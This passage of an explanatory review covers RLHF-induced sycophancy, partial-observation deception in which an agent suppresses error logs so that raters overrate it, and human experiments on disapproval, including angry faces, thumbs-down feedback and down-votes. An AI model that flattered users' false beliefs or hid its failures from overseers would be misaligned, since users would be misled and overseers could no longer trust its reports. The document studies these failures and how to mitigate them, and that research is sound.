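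Agreement may not explain the whole measured gap. The researchers did not control for length or emotional tone, so a reward model that gives high scores to an encouraging style would also appear to favour agreement. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one sample, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, for which the rate may differ.

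The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so if every agreeing answer outscores every correction, even slightly, a model that agrees 40% of the time will agree in 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of its selected answers at N = 4.

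Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and fell on those where corrections had scored higher. This is to be expected, since the same reward model measured the gap in scores and selected the answers. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers written specifically to agree or correct, and it still predicted whether selection would raise or lower sycophancy among a different model's ordinary answers. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it, which fits the theory, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

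### A penalty on agreement

If a reward model overrates agreement by 0.5, an obvious remedy is to take 0.5 off the score of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest correction that works. They look for the policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF. The solution is ordinary RLHF with a penalty λ on every answer that agrees with a false belief:

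λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the first example, λ = ½ × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. Agreement and correction now both score 0.5, so training leaves agreement at 40%. In the example with a few charming answers, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and about 0.53 at β = 2, so a developer who changes the optimisation pressure has to recalculate the penalty. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps agreement at its original rate only on average.

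The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but the model still agrees with the false belief 40% of the time, as it did before.

It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training will tend to exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing answers, perhaps those that accept the user's belief without saying so. With β = 2 and λ = 0.5, these grow from 8% to 19% of all answers, and overall agreement rises to 47%. The developer also has to know which users are wrong, because a penalty for agreeing with users who are right would push the model towards contradicting them.

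Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It remains unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, whereas real reward models learn from limited data and training only approximates the optimal solution.

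Even a penalty that works as intended could have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure towards other biases. For example, a model that no longer gains reward by agreeing might gain it by writing longer answers.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with feedback from explicit rules or other models, but AI raters can have the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports on a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that judged answers by a written set of principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet the fitted reward model gave it a positive weight. The researchers also fitted a version that rules out positive weights for undesirable behaviours, but this is possible only for behaviours someone has thought to list.

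### Raters who judge answers to their own questions

Earlier measurements had shown that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and choose the agreeing answer because it looks correct.

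Shared belief should matter most when the rater also wrote the prompt, as did the user who pressed thumbs-down when an assistant corrected the loan calculation. The researchers therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do the rating. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture.

Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer an answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers that answer 40% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts rate the answers, all the raters hold the belief, and the log-odds in favour of agreement are 1.39. If independent raters do it instead and 20% of them hold the belief, they prefer agreement 48% of the time, and the log-odds fall to −0.08. But if 70% of the independent raters hold the belief, they still prefer agreement 68% of the time.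 Independent raters would therefore help most with private errors, such as a slip in someone's own spreadsheet, and least with popular misconceptions.

An experimenter could test this by having authors and strangers rate the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. Authors might also mark down corrections out of pride, so a difference between the two groups would not show that shared belief was the cause. To isolate the effect of shared belief, the experimenter could ask the strangers what they believe before they see the answers, then compare the ratings from those who hold the false belief with the ratings from those who don't.

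### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters with no preference for agreement can still train a model to mislead them if they can't see everything it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only a partial record, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the model by the reward expected under that belief. The standard training algorithm treats these judgements as though the rater had seen everything, so it favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy.

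Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the best policy. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better and makes the rater overestimate its results more. In overjustification, a policy earns less real reward and makes the rater underestimate its results less. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

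They prove that if the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best policy, and the same events always produce the same record, then at least one of these failures must occur. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than another but is worse must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

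In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, software for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so let a hidden failure subtract 6. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time and the rater considers these two explanations equally likely.

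| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as it looks to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logs | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater gives the log −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for hiding a failure. The agent therefore scores higher by hiding a failure than by reporting it, so training favours suppressing errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure. The optimisation doesn't have to be extreme. If the agent starts out choosing normal logs and suppressed errors equally often, then under the reweighting formula, it suppresses errors 88% of the time at β = 2.

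More suspicion can lead to overjustification instead. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. A rater who is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure will score that choice at −4.4. Training then favours trying CUDA with normal logs, which earns −2.5 on average, while installing only the drivers would earn 1. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid being suspected of hiding a failure. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right choice.

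Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in small simulations with an artificial rater. The agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted. They did not test the predictions on language models.

They also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what the rater sees and believes. With this model, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed, but in the fourth the agent still suppressed errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't infer from the rater's judgements how much the rater values each kind of success. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed its good result to luck. Their method requires someone to specify the rater's beliefs, although they prove that small mistakes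 in these do little harm when the judgements leave no such ambiguity.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler change for raters who understand what they see but don't see everything. Developers would train the reward model only on what the raters saw, so that it doesn't learn to link their scores to events they missed. In theory, it could then score complete records more accurately than the raters could. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, address the same problem in language-model agents by rewarding a second model for exposing deception in the full record.

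Even a rater who sees everything the model did may not foresee the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from the one that Lang and colleagues study. For example, a user with a wrong loan total can read the whole of an answer that approves it, give the answer a thumbs-up, and learn the consequences of the mistake only when the client notices it.

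## Laboratory choices between money and an angry face

Formal models don't show how much money a person would give up to avoid disapproval. In *Integration of social and utilitarian factors in decision making* (Averbeck and Duchaine, 2009), participants chose repeatedly between photographs of a smiling face and an angry face. One face paid 10 pence on 60% of the occasions it was chosen, and the other on 40%. Participants knew they should win as much as possible, but they didn't know which face paid more often. They chose the smiling face more often than its record of wins justified.

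Later experiments with this task run in blocks of 26 choices. Before each block, the experimenters tell participants that the faces have new chances of winning. Over four blocks, the smiling face is the better choice twice and the angry face twice, so a preference for smiles helps as often as it hurts. The stakes are small. Someone who always picked the smiling face would expect to win £5.20 over the 104 choices, compared with £6.24 for someone who always picked the better face.

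### Measuring the bias

When one face has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%, the worse face often wins more in a short run, so picking it isn't necessarily a mistake. Researchers therefore compare each choice with that of an ideal observer, a calculation that uses the wins and losses so far and ignores the expressions. In *A Selective Emotional Decision-Making Bias Elicited by Facial Expressions*, Furl, Gallagher and Averbeck (2012) used an observer that picks the face with the higher proportion of wins in the block. For example, if a participant has tried each face twice, and the angry face won twice and the smiling face once, the observer picks the angry face.

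The bias is the difference between two error rates:

bias = P(picks smiling face | evidence favours angry face) − P(picks angry face | evidence favours smiling face)

In *Effects of Emotional Preferences on Value-based Decision-making*, Evans, Fleming and colleagues (2011) found that 18 participants chose the smiling face 30% of the time when the evidence favoured the angry one, and the angry face 24% of the time when the evidence favoured the smiling one. The difference of 6 percentage points measures bias towards the smiling face, because carelessness alone would produce both errors equally often. When the evidence favoured neither face, participants picked the smiling one about 60% of the time.

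The softmax rule turns these rates into a rough price. Participants chose a better-paying angry face with log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and a better-paying smiling face with log-odds of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. So the payoffs contributed about 1.00 and the expressions about 0.15. If participants on average perceived the true difference in payoff, 2 pence per choice, the smile was worth about 0.3 pence more to them than the angry face. (The 60% figure implies log-odds of 0.41, or about 0.8 pence.)

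Neither team paired an angry face with a neutral one, so this price isn't the disapproval weight of an angry face. Participants may have been seeking smiles as much as avoiding anger. Smiles have a value of their own. In *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour* (2024), participants on average preferred low-paying players who smiled genuinely to high-paying players who kept a neutral face.

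### Which pictures bias choices

An angry face is unpleasant to look at, so the bias could come from unpleasantness in general and have nothing to do with other people. Furl and colleagues tested this in five experiments, four of which used the choice task.

| Experiment | Participants | Pairs of pictures | Significant bias? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | Smiling and angry faces | Yes |
| 1 | 21 | Cute and threatening animals with visible expressions | Yes |
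| 1 | 21 | Appetising and disgusting food | No |
| 2 | 21 others | Animals without visible expressions, food, three kinds of scene, social and non-social words | No |
| 3 | 16 others | Neutral faces that differ in attractiveness or trustworthiness | No |
| 5 | The same 16 | Smiling and angry faces, with money to win | Yes |
| 5 | The same 16 | Smiling and angry faces, with money to lose | Yes |

The animals in the first experiment included a snake and a dog with threatening expressions. The bias disappeared in the second experiment, where the animals had no recognisable expression. The words "happy" and "angry" didn't bias choices either, so a thumbs-down icon may not affect people the way a scowl does.

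In the fourth experiment, the 16 participants rated every picture from extremely negative to extremely positive. Nearly all the pairs without faces differed in pleasantness at least as much as the smiling and angry faces did, and the size of the difference didn't predict the size of the bias. The strength of the feeling a picture evokes therefore doesn't seem to explain its effect on choices.

In the fifth experiment, participants started with $6. In some blocks they could only lose money, and choosing one face lost them 10 cents 60% of the time, while choosing the other did so 40% of the time. They still favoured the smiling face. The bias was somewhat smaller than when they could win money, but Furl and colleagues report that the difference was not significant (P = 0.21). However, their test statistic, F(1,225) = 3.57, corresponds to a P value of about 0.06 before any correction for multiple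 tests, so the bias may well be weaker when people learn from losses.

The evidence that facial expressions bias choices is stronger than the evidence that nothing else does. Samples of 21 and 16 people can easily be too small to detect a small bias, and the third experiment had only two blocks for attractiveness and two for trustworthiness. The second experiment included no facial expressions, so it provides no direct comparison with them. Several of the tests also appear to treat each block as a separate observation, with 83 degrees of freedom from 21 people. Blocks from the same person aren't independent, so these tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

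### Evidence from brain imaging and drugs

Evans and colleagues tested whether a smile influences choices the way a little extra money would. They fitted a four-parameter model to each participant's choices. Two parameters measured how strongly the participant reacted to wins and losses. The third gave the smiling face an initial advantage, and the fourth gave feedback from the smiling face more weight than feedback from the angry one. Both the initial advantage and the extra weight were reliably above zero.

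With the average head start, the model begins a block with an estimated win rate of 63% for the smiling face and 37% for the angry face. These starting estimates carry as much weight as two observed outcomes, so after ten choices of a face, its starting estimate makes up only a sixth of the current one. The raised starting estimate in the prior model of advice also fades with experience. The fourth parameter, however, can keep affecting choices throughout the block.

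The participants made their choices in a scanner that measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The ventral striatum, a region associated with reward learning, responded to wins and prediction errors. But how strongly a participant preferred smiles correlated with activity in the temporo-parietal junction and the dorsal anterior cingulate, which researchers associate with working out what other people think and intend. Evans and colleagues concluded that expressions influence choices partly outside the brain's reward circuitry.

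Eighteen people is a small sample for a study of individual differences, and a region that is active when people think about others may also be active for other reasons. Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't refute the weighted-sum model, which describes how reward and disapproval combine but not where the brain computes them. A learner that keeps separate estimates of the two might well use different regions for them.

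Evans, Shergill and Averbeck (2010) tested the effect of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, in *Oxytocin decreases aversion to angry faces in an associative learning task*. The hormone reduced the bias against angry faces by increasing choices of the angry face when the evidence favoured it, according to the summary in *Effects of Dopamine on Sensitivity to Social Bias in Parkinson's Disease* (Djamshidian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2012). *A Direct Examination of the Effect of Intranasal Administration of Oxytocin* (Theodoridou, Penton-Voak and Rowe, 2013) describes two prominent theories, that oxytocin makes people more willing to approach others and that it makes social signals more noticeable. The 2010 result fits the first theory better, because more noticeable expressions should, if anything, have increased the bias.

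Djamshidian and colleagues gave the same task to about 50 patients with Parkinson's disease, both on and off medication that acts on the dopamine system. The medication reduced patients' bias towards smiles but had no detectable effect on how well they learned overall which face paid better, even though dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in reward learning. In patients who had developed impulsive behaviours such as pathological gambling, however, it increased learning from losses and reduced learning from wins. Most of the patient groups learned no better than chance overall, so the results on learning are hard to interpret. Sixteen healthy volunteers with an average age of 59 also favoured the smiling face, so the bias isn't confined to the younger adults tested in most of these experiments.

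### Angry faces on the better decks

In *Avoidant decision making in social anxiety*, Pittig, Pawlikowski and colleagues (2014) made avoiding angry faces a losing strategy throughout the experiment. Thirty-eight students with widely varying levels of social anxiety drew 100 cards from four decks. Two decks showed happy faces and lost an average of $250 per ten cards, and two showed angry faces and gained $250 per ten cards. To draw a card, students had to click a small square in the middle of the face, so they couldn't choose a deck without looking at the face.

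In the first 20 draws, students took an average of 7.2 cards from the good decks, where random choice would give 10. This average rose to 8.4, 9.2, 9.6 and 10.3 over the next four blocks. Over the whole task, these choices imply an average loss of about $265, whereas a student who drew only from the good decks would expect to gain $2,500. But the money was virtual and the students took part for course credit, so they lost no real money by favouring the happy faces.

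Students also rated how often they avoided each of 24 social situations. Every extra point on this scale predicted 0.06 fewer good cards in the first 20 draws, so a student one standard deviation above the average took about 0.8 fewer. Social avoidance did not predict later choices. The early effect was concentrated among avoidant students whose skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose before they drew from an angry deck. Pittig and colleagues tested many such combinations, so this pattern could be due to chance.

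People who were more anxious in general made fewer good choices in all five blocks. Pittig and colleagues suspect that this had more to do with the wins and losses than with the faces. Other researchers had already linked general anxiety to performance in the original card game, which has no faces, although their results were mixed.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the faces from that of the decks, because the researchers never put the happy faces on the good decks. The bad decks had larger wins as well as larger losses, so a student could have started with them for the larger wins. If the pairing were reversed, with angry faces on the bad decks, students who avoid angry faces should do unusually well. If the socially avoidant students still drew fewer good cards, their dislike of angry faces could not be the reason. Averbeck and Duchaine's task deals with this problem by swapping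 the payoffs between the faces.

Pittig and colleagues also note that healthy people usually come to prefer the good decks in the original game, whereas their students finished close to chance. The students may have been avoiding angry faces, or emotional pictures may have disrupted their choices more generally. In *Effects of affective arousal on choice behavior*, Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2015) showed 66 participants a face before each choice between two decks of cards. The face wasn't tied to either deck, so participants couldn't avoid it by switching decks. Those who saw angry faces on half the trials still won less than those who saw only neutral faces, and so did those who saw happy faces. Liu and colleagues attribute this to emotional arousal. A gambling task with neutral faces on all four decks would show how much of the students' poor performance was due to the emotional expressions.

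### Pictures that don't react

In both the two-face task and the card game, the expression is part of the option. An angry face is angry before the participant chooses it and stays angry whether the choice wins or loses. Both faces appear again on the next trial, even if the participant chose the smiling one. Nobody disapproves of anything the participant does, and Evans and colleagues note that their task contained no social feedback. Participants therefore have prediction errors only about money, not about disapproval. The results show that people avoid choosing a sign of disapproval, but not how they learn after someone disapproves of them.

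The reason participants avoid the angry face is also uncertain. Furl and colleagues call the choices irrational and write that participants expected more money from the smiling face. But participants could know which face pays better and give up a fraction of a penny because clicking on an angry stranger feels unpleasant. That would be a matter of taste rather than an error, although it goes against the instruction to maximise winnings. Asking participants at the end of each block how often each face had won would help to separate the two explanations. Pittig and colleagues asked about the decks only after the last card. The students' answers indicated that they had learned which decks were better, even though they hadn't come to prefer them. This suggests taste rather than error, but the students may have worked out the payoffs too late to use them.

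Hengen and Alpers (2021), in *Stress Makes the Difference*, instead showed the face after the choice. Their 87 participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earned 5 cents per pump, and could stop and collect the money at any time. If the balloon burst, they lost what they had earned on it and saw a face. Participants knew from the balloon's colour whether the face would be angry, calm, or either with equal probability. Half of the participants also expected to give a videotaped speech afterwards. The faces had no detectable effect on how far people pumped or how much they earned, even among socially anxious participants.

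The game could easily have missed a modest dislike of angry faces. The chance that the next pump bursts the balloon is 1/(128 − n) after n pumps, so a player who wants to maximise winnings should stop after about 63 pumps. If seeing an angry face instead of a calm one is as bad as losing w cents, the next pump is worth making only while

5 × (127 − n) > 5n + w

so the best stopping point falls by w/10 pumps. An angry face as bad as losing 10 cents would lower it by a single pump. If people dislike angry faces about as much as the two-face task suggests, the change would be much smaller than that.

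A burst is also a matter of chance, so the angry face doesn't express anyone's opinion of the decision to pump. *The subjective value of a smile alters social behaviour* (2019) describes a task in which a face comes closer to reacting to the participant's choice. The participant tries to pick the same side of a virtual coin as an opponent on the screen. A match wins the participant 2 pence, and some opponents smile at a match and frown at a mismatch. In both games, however, the unpleasant expression appears only when the participant fails to win money, whereas an experiment on the conflict between reward and disapproval needs someone who frowns at the choice that pays.

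## People whose choices are rated by others

Peng and colleagues added ratings of participants' choices to the card game with four decks. Of their 192 participants, 39 played alone. The other 153 believed that an online partner could see their screen. After each payout, they saw a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that appeared to come from the partner but was produced by a computer program. Participants drew up to 120 cards and knew that their pay depended on their winnings.

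The bad decks give larger immediate wins but lose money overall. Every ten cards win 100 yuan of game money and lose 125, for a net loss of 25 yuan. The good decks win only 50 yuan per ten cards but lose 25, for a net gain of 25. Some participants had a partner who gave informative verdicts, and others had one who gave random verdicts.

| | Good decks | Bad decks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gain per card | 5 yuan | 10 yuan |
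| Average loss per card | 2.5 yuan | 12.5 yuan |
| Chance of a thumbs-down, informative partner | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of a thumbs-down, random partner | 20% | 20% |

The researchers also described the partner as either a novice who knew nothing about the game or an expert who had learned how to find the better decks. They paired each description with either informative or random feedback, which made four social groups.

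Participants with informative partners chose the good decks more often than those with random partners, and participants with experts chose them more often than those with novices. Informative feedback clearly helped when it came from an expert but made no detectable difference when it came from a novice, although the direct test of whether its effect depended on the partner being an expert or a novice fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). This pattern fits the information model. If a thumbs-down were merely unpleasant, participants would have had as much reason to avoid one from a novice as one from an expert, unless an expert's disapproval hurts more.

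The benefit was modest. Participants with informative partners drew fewer than 60% of their cards from the good decks, so they got a thumbs-up for at most about 56% of their choices. Participants with random partners got a thumbs-up for 80% of their choices and chose worse. The share of good cards rose at a similar rate in all five groups, including people who played alone. Peng and colleagues compared the overall share only among the social groups, so their results show that informative verdicts led to better choices than random ones, but not that they led to better choices than playing alone.

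Informative disapproval conflicted with the larger immediate gain but agreed with the long-run reward. A participant who had not yet had many losses would have seen the bad decks pay twice as much as the good ones, so a thumbs-down on a bad deck contradicted their experience so far. In the weighted-sum model, a good card was worth 2.5 − 0.2w and a bad one −2.5 − 0.8w, so any dislike of disapproval made the good decks more attractive relative to the bad ones. Good cards received a thumbs-down 20% of the time in every social group, never more often than bad cards.

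The study could have created a lasting conflict by adding a group whose partner disapproved of 80% of good cards and 20% of bad ones. Someone with a disapproval weight of 5/0.6, or about 8.3 yuan, would then find the two kinds of deck equally attractive. Participants' choices in this group would show roughly how much money they would give up to avoid a thumbs-down.

### Lower learning rates and lower self-esteem

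Peng and colleagues fitted a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. Both rates were lower in all four social groups than among the people who played alone. Across the four groups, the estimates are consistent with a drop of 0.14 to 0.55 for gains and 0.03 to 0.32 for losses.

A lower learning rate can help in this game. One of the bad decks wins nine times out of ten and loses 125 yuan the other time. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α = 0.6, that loss has a weight of less than 1% in the player's estimate after five more cards from the deck. With α = 0.2 it still has a weight of about 7%, closer to its actual frequency of 10%.

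But the rates also fell in the two groups whose partners gave random verdicts, so useful advice can't be the whole explanation. The fitted model left out the verdicts, so if a participant abandoned a deck because of a thumbs-down, the change would show up as a response to money or as noise. The lower rates may therefore be weak evidence of how participants learned from their winnings. Getting a verdict after every card could also have distracted participants.

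Whether a thumbs-down is unpleasant in itself is a separate question. In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) told 40 people that strangers had read their online profiles, then showed them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from one stranger after another. The strangers came from four groups, which approved 85%, 70%, 30% or 15% of the time. Participants learned the ranking of the groups beforehand and predicted each verdict before they saw it.

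Participants' self-esteem fell most after a thumbs-down from the most approving group. A model based on prediction errors explained their self-esteem ratings better than one based only on whether each verdict was good or bad. In the fitted model, the effect of an error shrank to about 65% of its previous size with each new verdict, so most of it was gone after verdicts from three more strangers.

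A thumbs-down icon can evidently hurt people who take it as a judgement of themselves. However, the participants could do nothing to win a stranger's approval, so the experiment doesn't show how they would change their behaviour to avoid another. In the card game, the verdict was about a deck, so participants may have cared much less.

### Angry faces and crosses in the Tipping Game

*Benefits of social vs. non-social feedback on learning and generosity* (Colombo, Stankevicius and Seriès, 2014) compared feedback from faces with feedback from symbols that carried the same information. Forty students imagined eating at restaurants in an unfamiliar country. On each turn they saw the quality of the service and the size of the bill, then chose a tip. After good service, a tip that met the local norm usually had an 80% chance of positive feedback, and a lower tip had a 20% chance. Half the students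 saw a happy or angry face as feedback, and the other half saw a tick or a cross.

The norm changed every 40 turns. The students knew that they had to learn it while saving as much game money as possible, and that the best performer would win £20. Nobody received the tips.

Disapproval and saving pull in opposite directions here. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the students, who all lived in the UK, arrived with a habit of tipping about 13%. On an average bill of 18 units, a tip of 23% costs 1.8 units more than that. If the norm is 23%, the larger tip also lowers the chance of negative feedback from 80% to 20%, so it is worth paying if avoiding one angry face is worth more than 1.8/0.6 = 3 units. If the norm is 50%, a tip that meets it costs about 6.7 units more than the habitual one, and avoiding an angry face has to be worth about 11. (The prize also rewarded learning the norm, so students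 had a reason to avoid negative feedback even if they didn't mind it.)

A second experiment with 40 other students added a norm below the usual British tip and a block with more reliable feedback. In both experiments, the students who saw faces tipped more on average in every block.

| Experiment and block | Norm | Extra tip by students who saw faces, as a share of the bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, first block | 23% | 1.0 points (not significant) |
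| 1, second block | 50% | 4.9 points |
| 1, third block | 23% | 8.2 points |
| 2, first block | 23% | 7.2 points |
| 2, second block | 7% | 1.8 points |
| 2, third block | 23% | 2.9 points |
| 2, fourth block | 50% | 10.6 points |

The block with a norm of 7% helps separate generosity from learning. In the other blocks, a student who became more generous for any reason would have appeared to learn the norm better. In the 7% block, students had to tip less than usual to match the norm, but those who saw faces tipped more than those who saw symbols and so ended up further from it. The extra money didn't improve their chance of a smile, which was the same for any tip above 7%.

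Colombo and colleagues also counted students as learners if their average tip moved significantly towards the new norm from one block to the next. By this measure, 12 of the 20 students who saw faces learned in the first experiment, compared with 7 of the 19 who saw symbols. In the second experiment, the figures were 17 and 10 out of 20. Faces may therefore have helped some students to learn as well as making them more generous.

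To explain the difference, the researchers fitted a learning model in which

reward = tanh(w_out × feedback − w_econ × tip/bill)

Feedback is 1 if positive and 0 if negative, w_out is the value of positive feedback, and w_econ is the student's sensitivity to the cost of a tip. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the first experiment, the average w_econ was 0.004 for students who saw faces and 0.038 for students who saw symbols. In the second, the averages were 0.002 and 0.081. Colombo and colleagues concluded that faces made people care less about money.

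The model could hardly have supported the other conclusion, that people cared more about a face than about a tick or cross. The average fitted values of w_out ranged from 3.8 to 5.7, where tanh is almost flat, so moving from the lowest value to the highest changes the reward for positive feedback by less than 0.001. A student who strongly wanted to avoid angry faces and one who had stopped caring about game money could therefore be hard to tell apart using this model. The two changes are also hard to distinguish in the weighted-sum model, since both increase how much money a person will give up to avoid disapproval.

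The effects were small, as Colombo and colleagues acknowledge. The difference between faces and symbols explained 0.2% to 6.8% of the variation in tips, depending on the block. Their tests also overstate the strength of the evidence because they treated every tip as a separate observation, which gave over 1,500 degrees of freedom from about 40 people. In the third block of the first experiment, tips had a standard deviation of 68% of the bill, so a few very large tips may have produced much of the difference. And since angry faces are emotional as well as social, an unpleasant picture without a person in it might have had the same effect.

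Even so, the comparison is useful because a cross and an angry face gave students the same evidence about the norm. A learner who used disapproval only as information should have tipped the same amount in both conditions.

### Disapproval points in a public-goods game

In *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2003), real people expressed disapproval, mostly of the choice that paid the individual best. Students in the United States and France played in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 units and decided how many to put into a group account. Each unit in the account paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. A player who contributed one unit therefore lost 0.6, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. A player earned most in that round by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

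After ten rounds, the researchers let players see each other's contributions and send each other between 0 and 10 points. In some groups, the points only expressed disapproval, and were free to send and took nothing from the recipient. In other groups, each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10% and cost the sender money as well. After another ten rounds, players could no longer send points.

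With free points, the average contribution rose from 6.55 units in the first ten rounds to 8.97 in the next ten. With monetary punishment, it rose from 6.03 to 11.14. Contributions under the two systems were about the same for the first five rounds with points, but by the tenth, players who faced monetary punishment contributed significantly more. Once the points were removed, average contributions fell in all 23 groups, to similar levels under both systems.

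A player who alone contributed 2.42 units more, the average rise with free points, would lose about 1.45 units per round, or 5 US cents. If all four players did so, each would gain 1.45 units. Disapproval thus pushed each player towards a choice that lowered their own expected reward in that round but made the group richer. Monetary punishment produced higher contributions, but the punishments used up money, so average earnings in the last five rounds with points were similar under the two systems.

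The free points could also have worked as a threat, because a player who received ten points might expect the sender to contribute less in future, which would cost the player real money. Masclet and colleagues tested this by reshuffling some groups after every round, so that nobody met the same person twice in a row. With free points, players in reshuffled groups contributed 4.97 units on average, significantly less than the 8.97 in fixed groups. Repeated contact therefore seems to account for at least part of the effect, though only three sessions used reshuffled groups.

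Players sent more points to people who had contributed less than the group average, and to people who had contributed less than the sender. When points were free, recipients on average raised their next contribution only if they had received more than 15 of the possible 30 points, which was more than any one person could send. With monetary punishment, a single point was enough. Masclet and colleagues suggest that free disapproval may work only if recipients see some agreement among the others that they contributed too little.

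This last result compares people who had behaved differently, since those who received the most points had usually contributed the least and so had the most room to increase. The researchers accounted for each player's distance from the group average and still found that low contributors raised their contributions more when they received more points. But they call it a conjecture that the points caused the increase, because something else associated with receiving points could have caused it.

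The rise in contributions when points became available is better evidence, because the experimenters chose the timing. However, they introduced the points at a fresh start after a ten-round segment, and the fresh start might itself have encouraged people to cooperate again. But the third segment was also a fresh start, and contributions were lower then.

### Down-votes on news comments

Outside the laboratory, disapproval seems to have made people's behaviour worse. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on the websites of CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They found that people whose comments were voted down went on to write worse comments, and to write more often. If votes worked like rewards and punishments, these people should have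 written better comments or fewer of them.

They called a comment negatively rated if its share of up-votes was in the lowest quarter for the site, counting only comments with at least ten votes. They had first asked 66 people how they would feel about different combinations of votes, and the share of up-votes explained the answers better than the number of up-votes did. But because most votes on these sites are positive, the lowest quarter includes comments with up to 73% up-votes on CNN and up to 96% on Breitbart. A Breitbart comment with 19 up-votes and one down-vote would count as negatively rated.

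Bad comments get more down-votes, so simply comparing authors would prove little. Cheng and colleagues instead compared comments of similar quality that received different ratings. To measure quality, they trained a model to predict a comment's share of up-votes from its text alone. They then paired a positively rated comment with a negatively rated one of almost identical predicted quality, whose author had a similar number of past comments and a similar share of up-votes on them. This produced 35,640 pairs on CNN.

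The predicted quality of an author's next three comments fell on all four sites after a negative rating, but did not change consistently after a positive one. In a similar comparison, authors posted about 30% more often after a negative rating, 20% more often after a positive one, and about 15% less often after receiving no votes. Negatively rated authors were also more likely to down-vote other people in the week after the rating than in the week before it.

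The pairs may be less well matched than they look. The model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual shares of up-votes, so they missed most of what voters responded to. Two comments with the same predicted quality could differ in rudeness, relevance or factual accuracy. If someone in a bad mood picks a fight, their first hostile comment might draw down-votes and their next three might be worse, but the mood would have produced those three even without the down-votes. Cheng and colleagues argue that quarrels can't be the whole explanation, since the decline also appears when commenters move to other articles and different people vote on their comments. But a commenter's mood can persist from one article to the next.

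Another result points to the same weakness. On CNN, after an author's comment was rated negatively, the author's later comments on the same article received a share of up-votes 48 percentage points lower than the model predicted from their text. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that voters become biased against the author. But voters may have noticed faults in the later comments that the model missed, and the first comment may have had the same faults.

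Some of the fall in quality could also be regression to the mean. Negatively rated comments on CNN had an average predicted quality of 0.810 before matching, but the matched ones averaged 0.828. Because these were slightly better than usual for negatively rated comments, later comments by the same authors would tend to be worse whatever the votes had been. Matching authors on their past ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because past ratings are an imperfect guide to how well someone writes.

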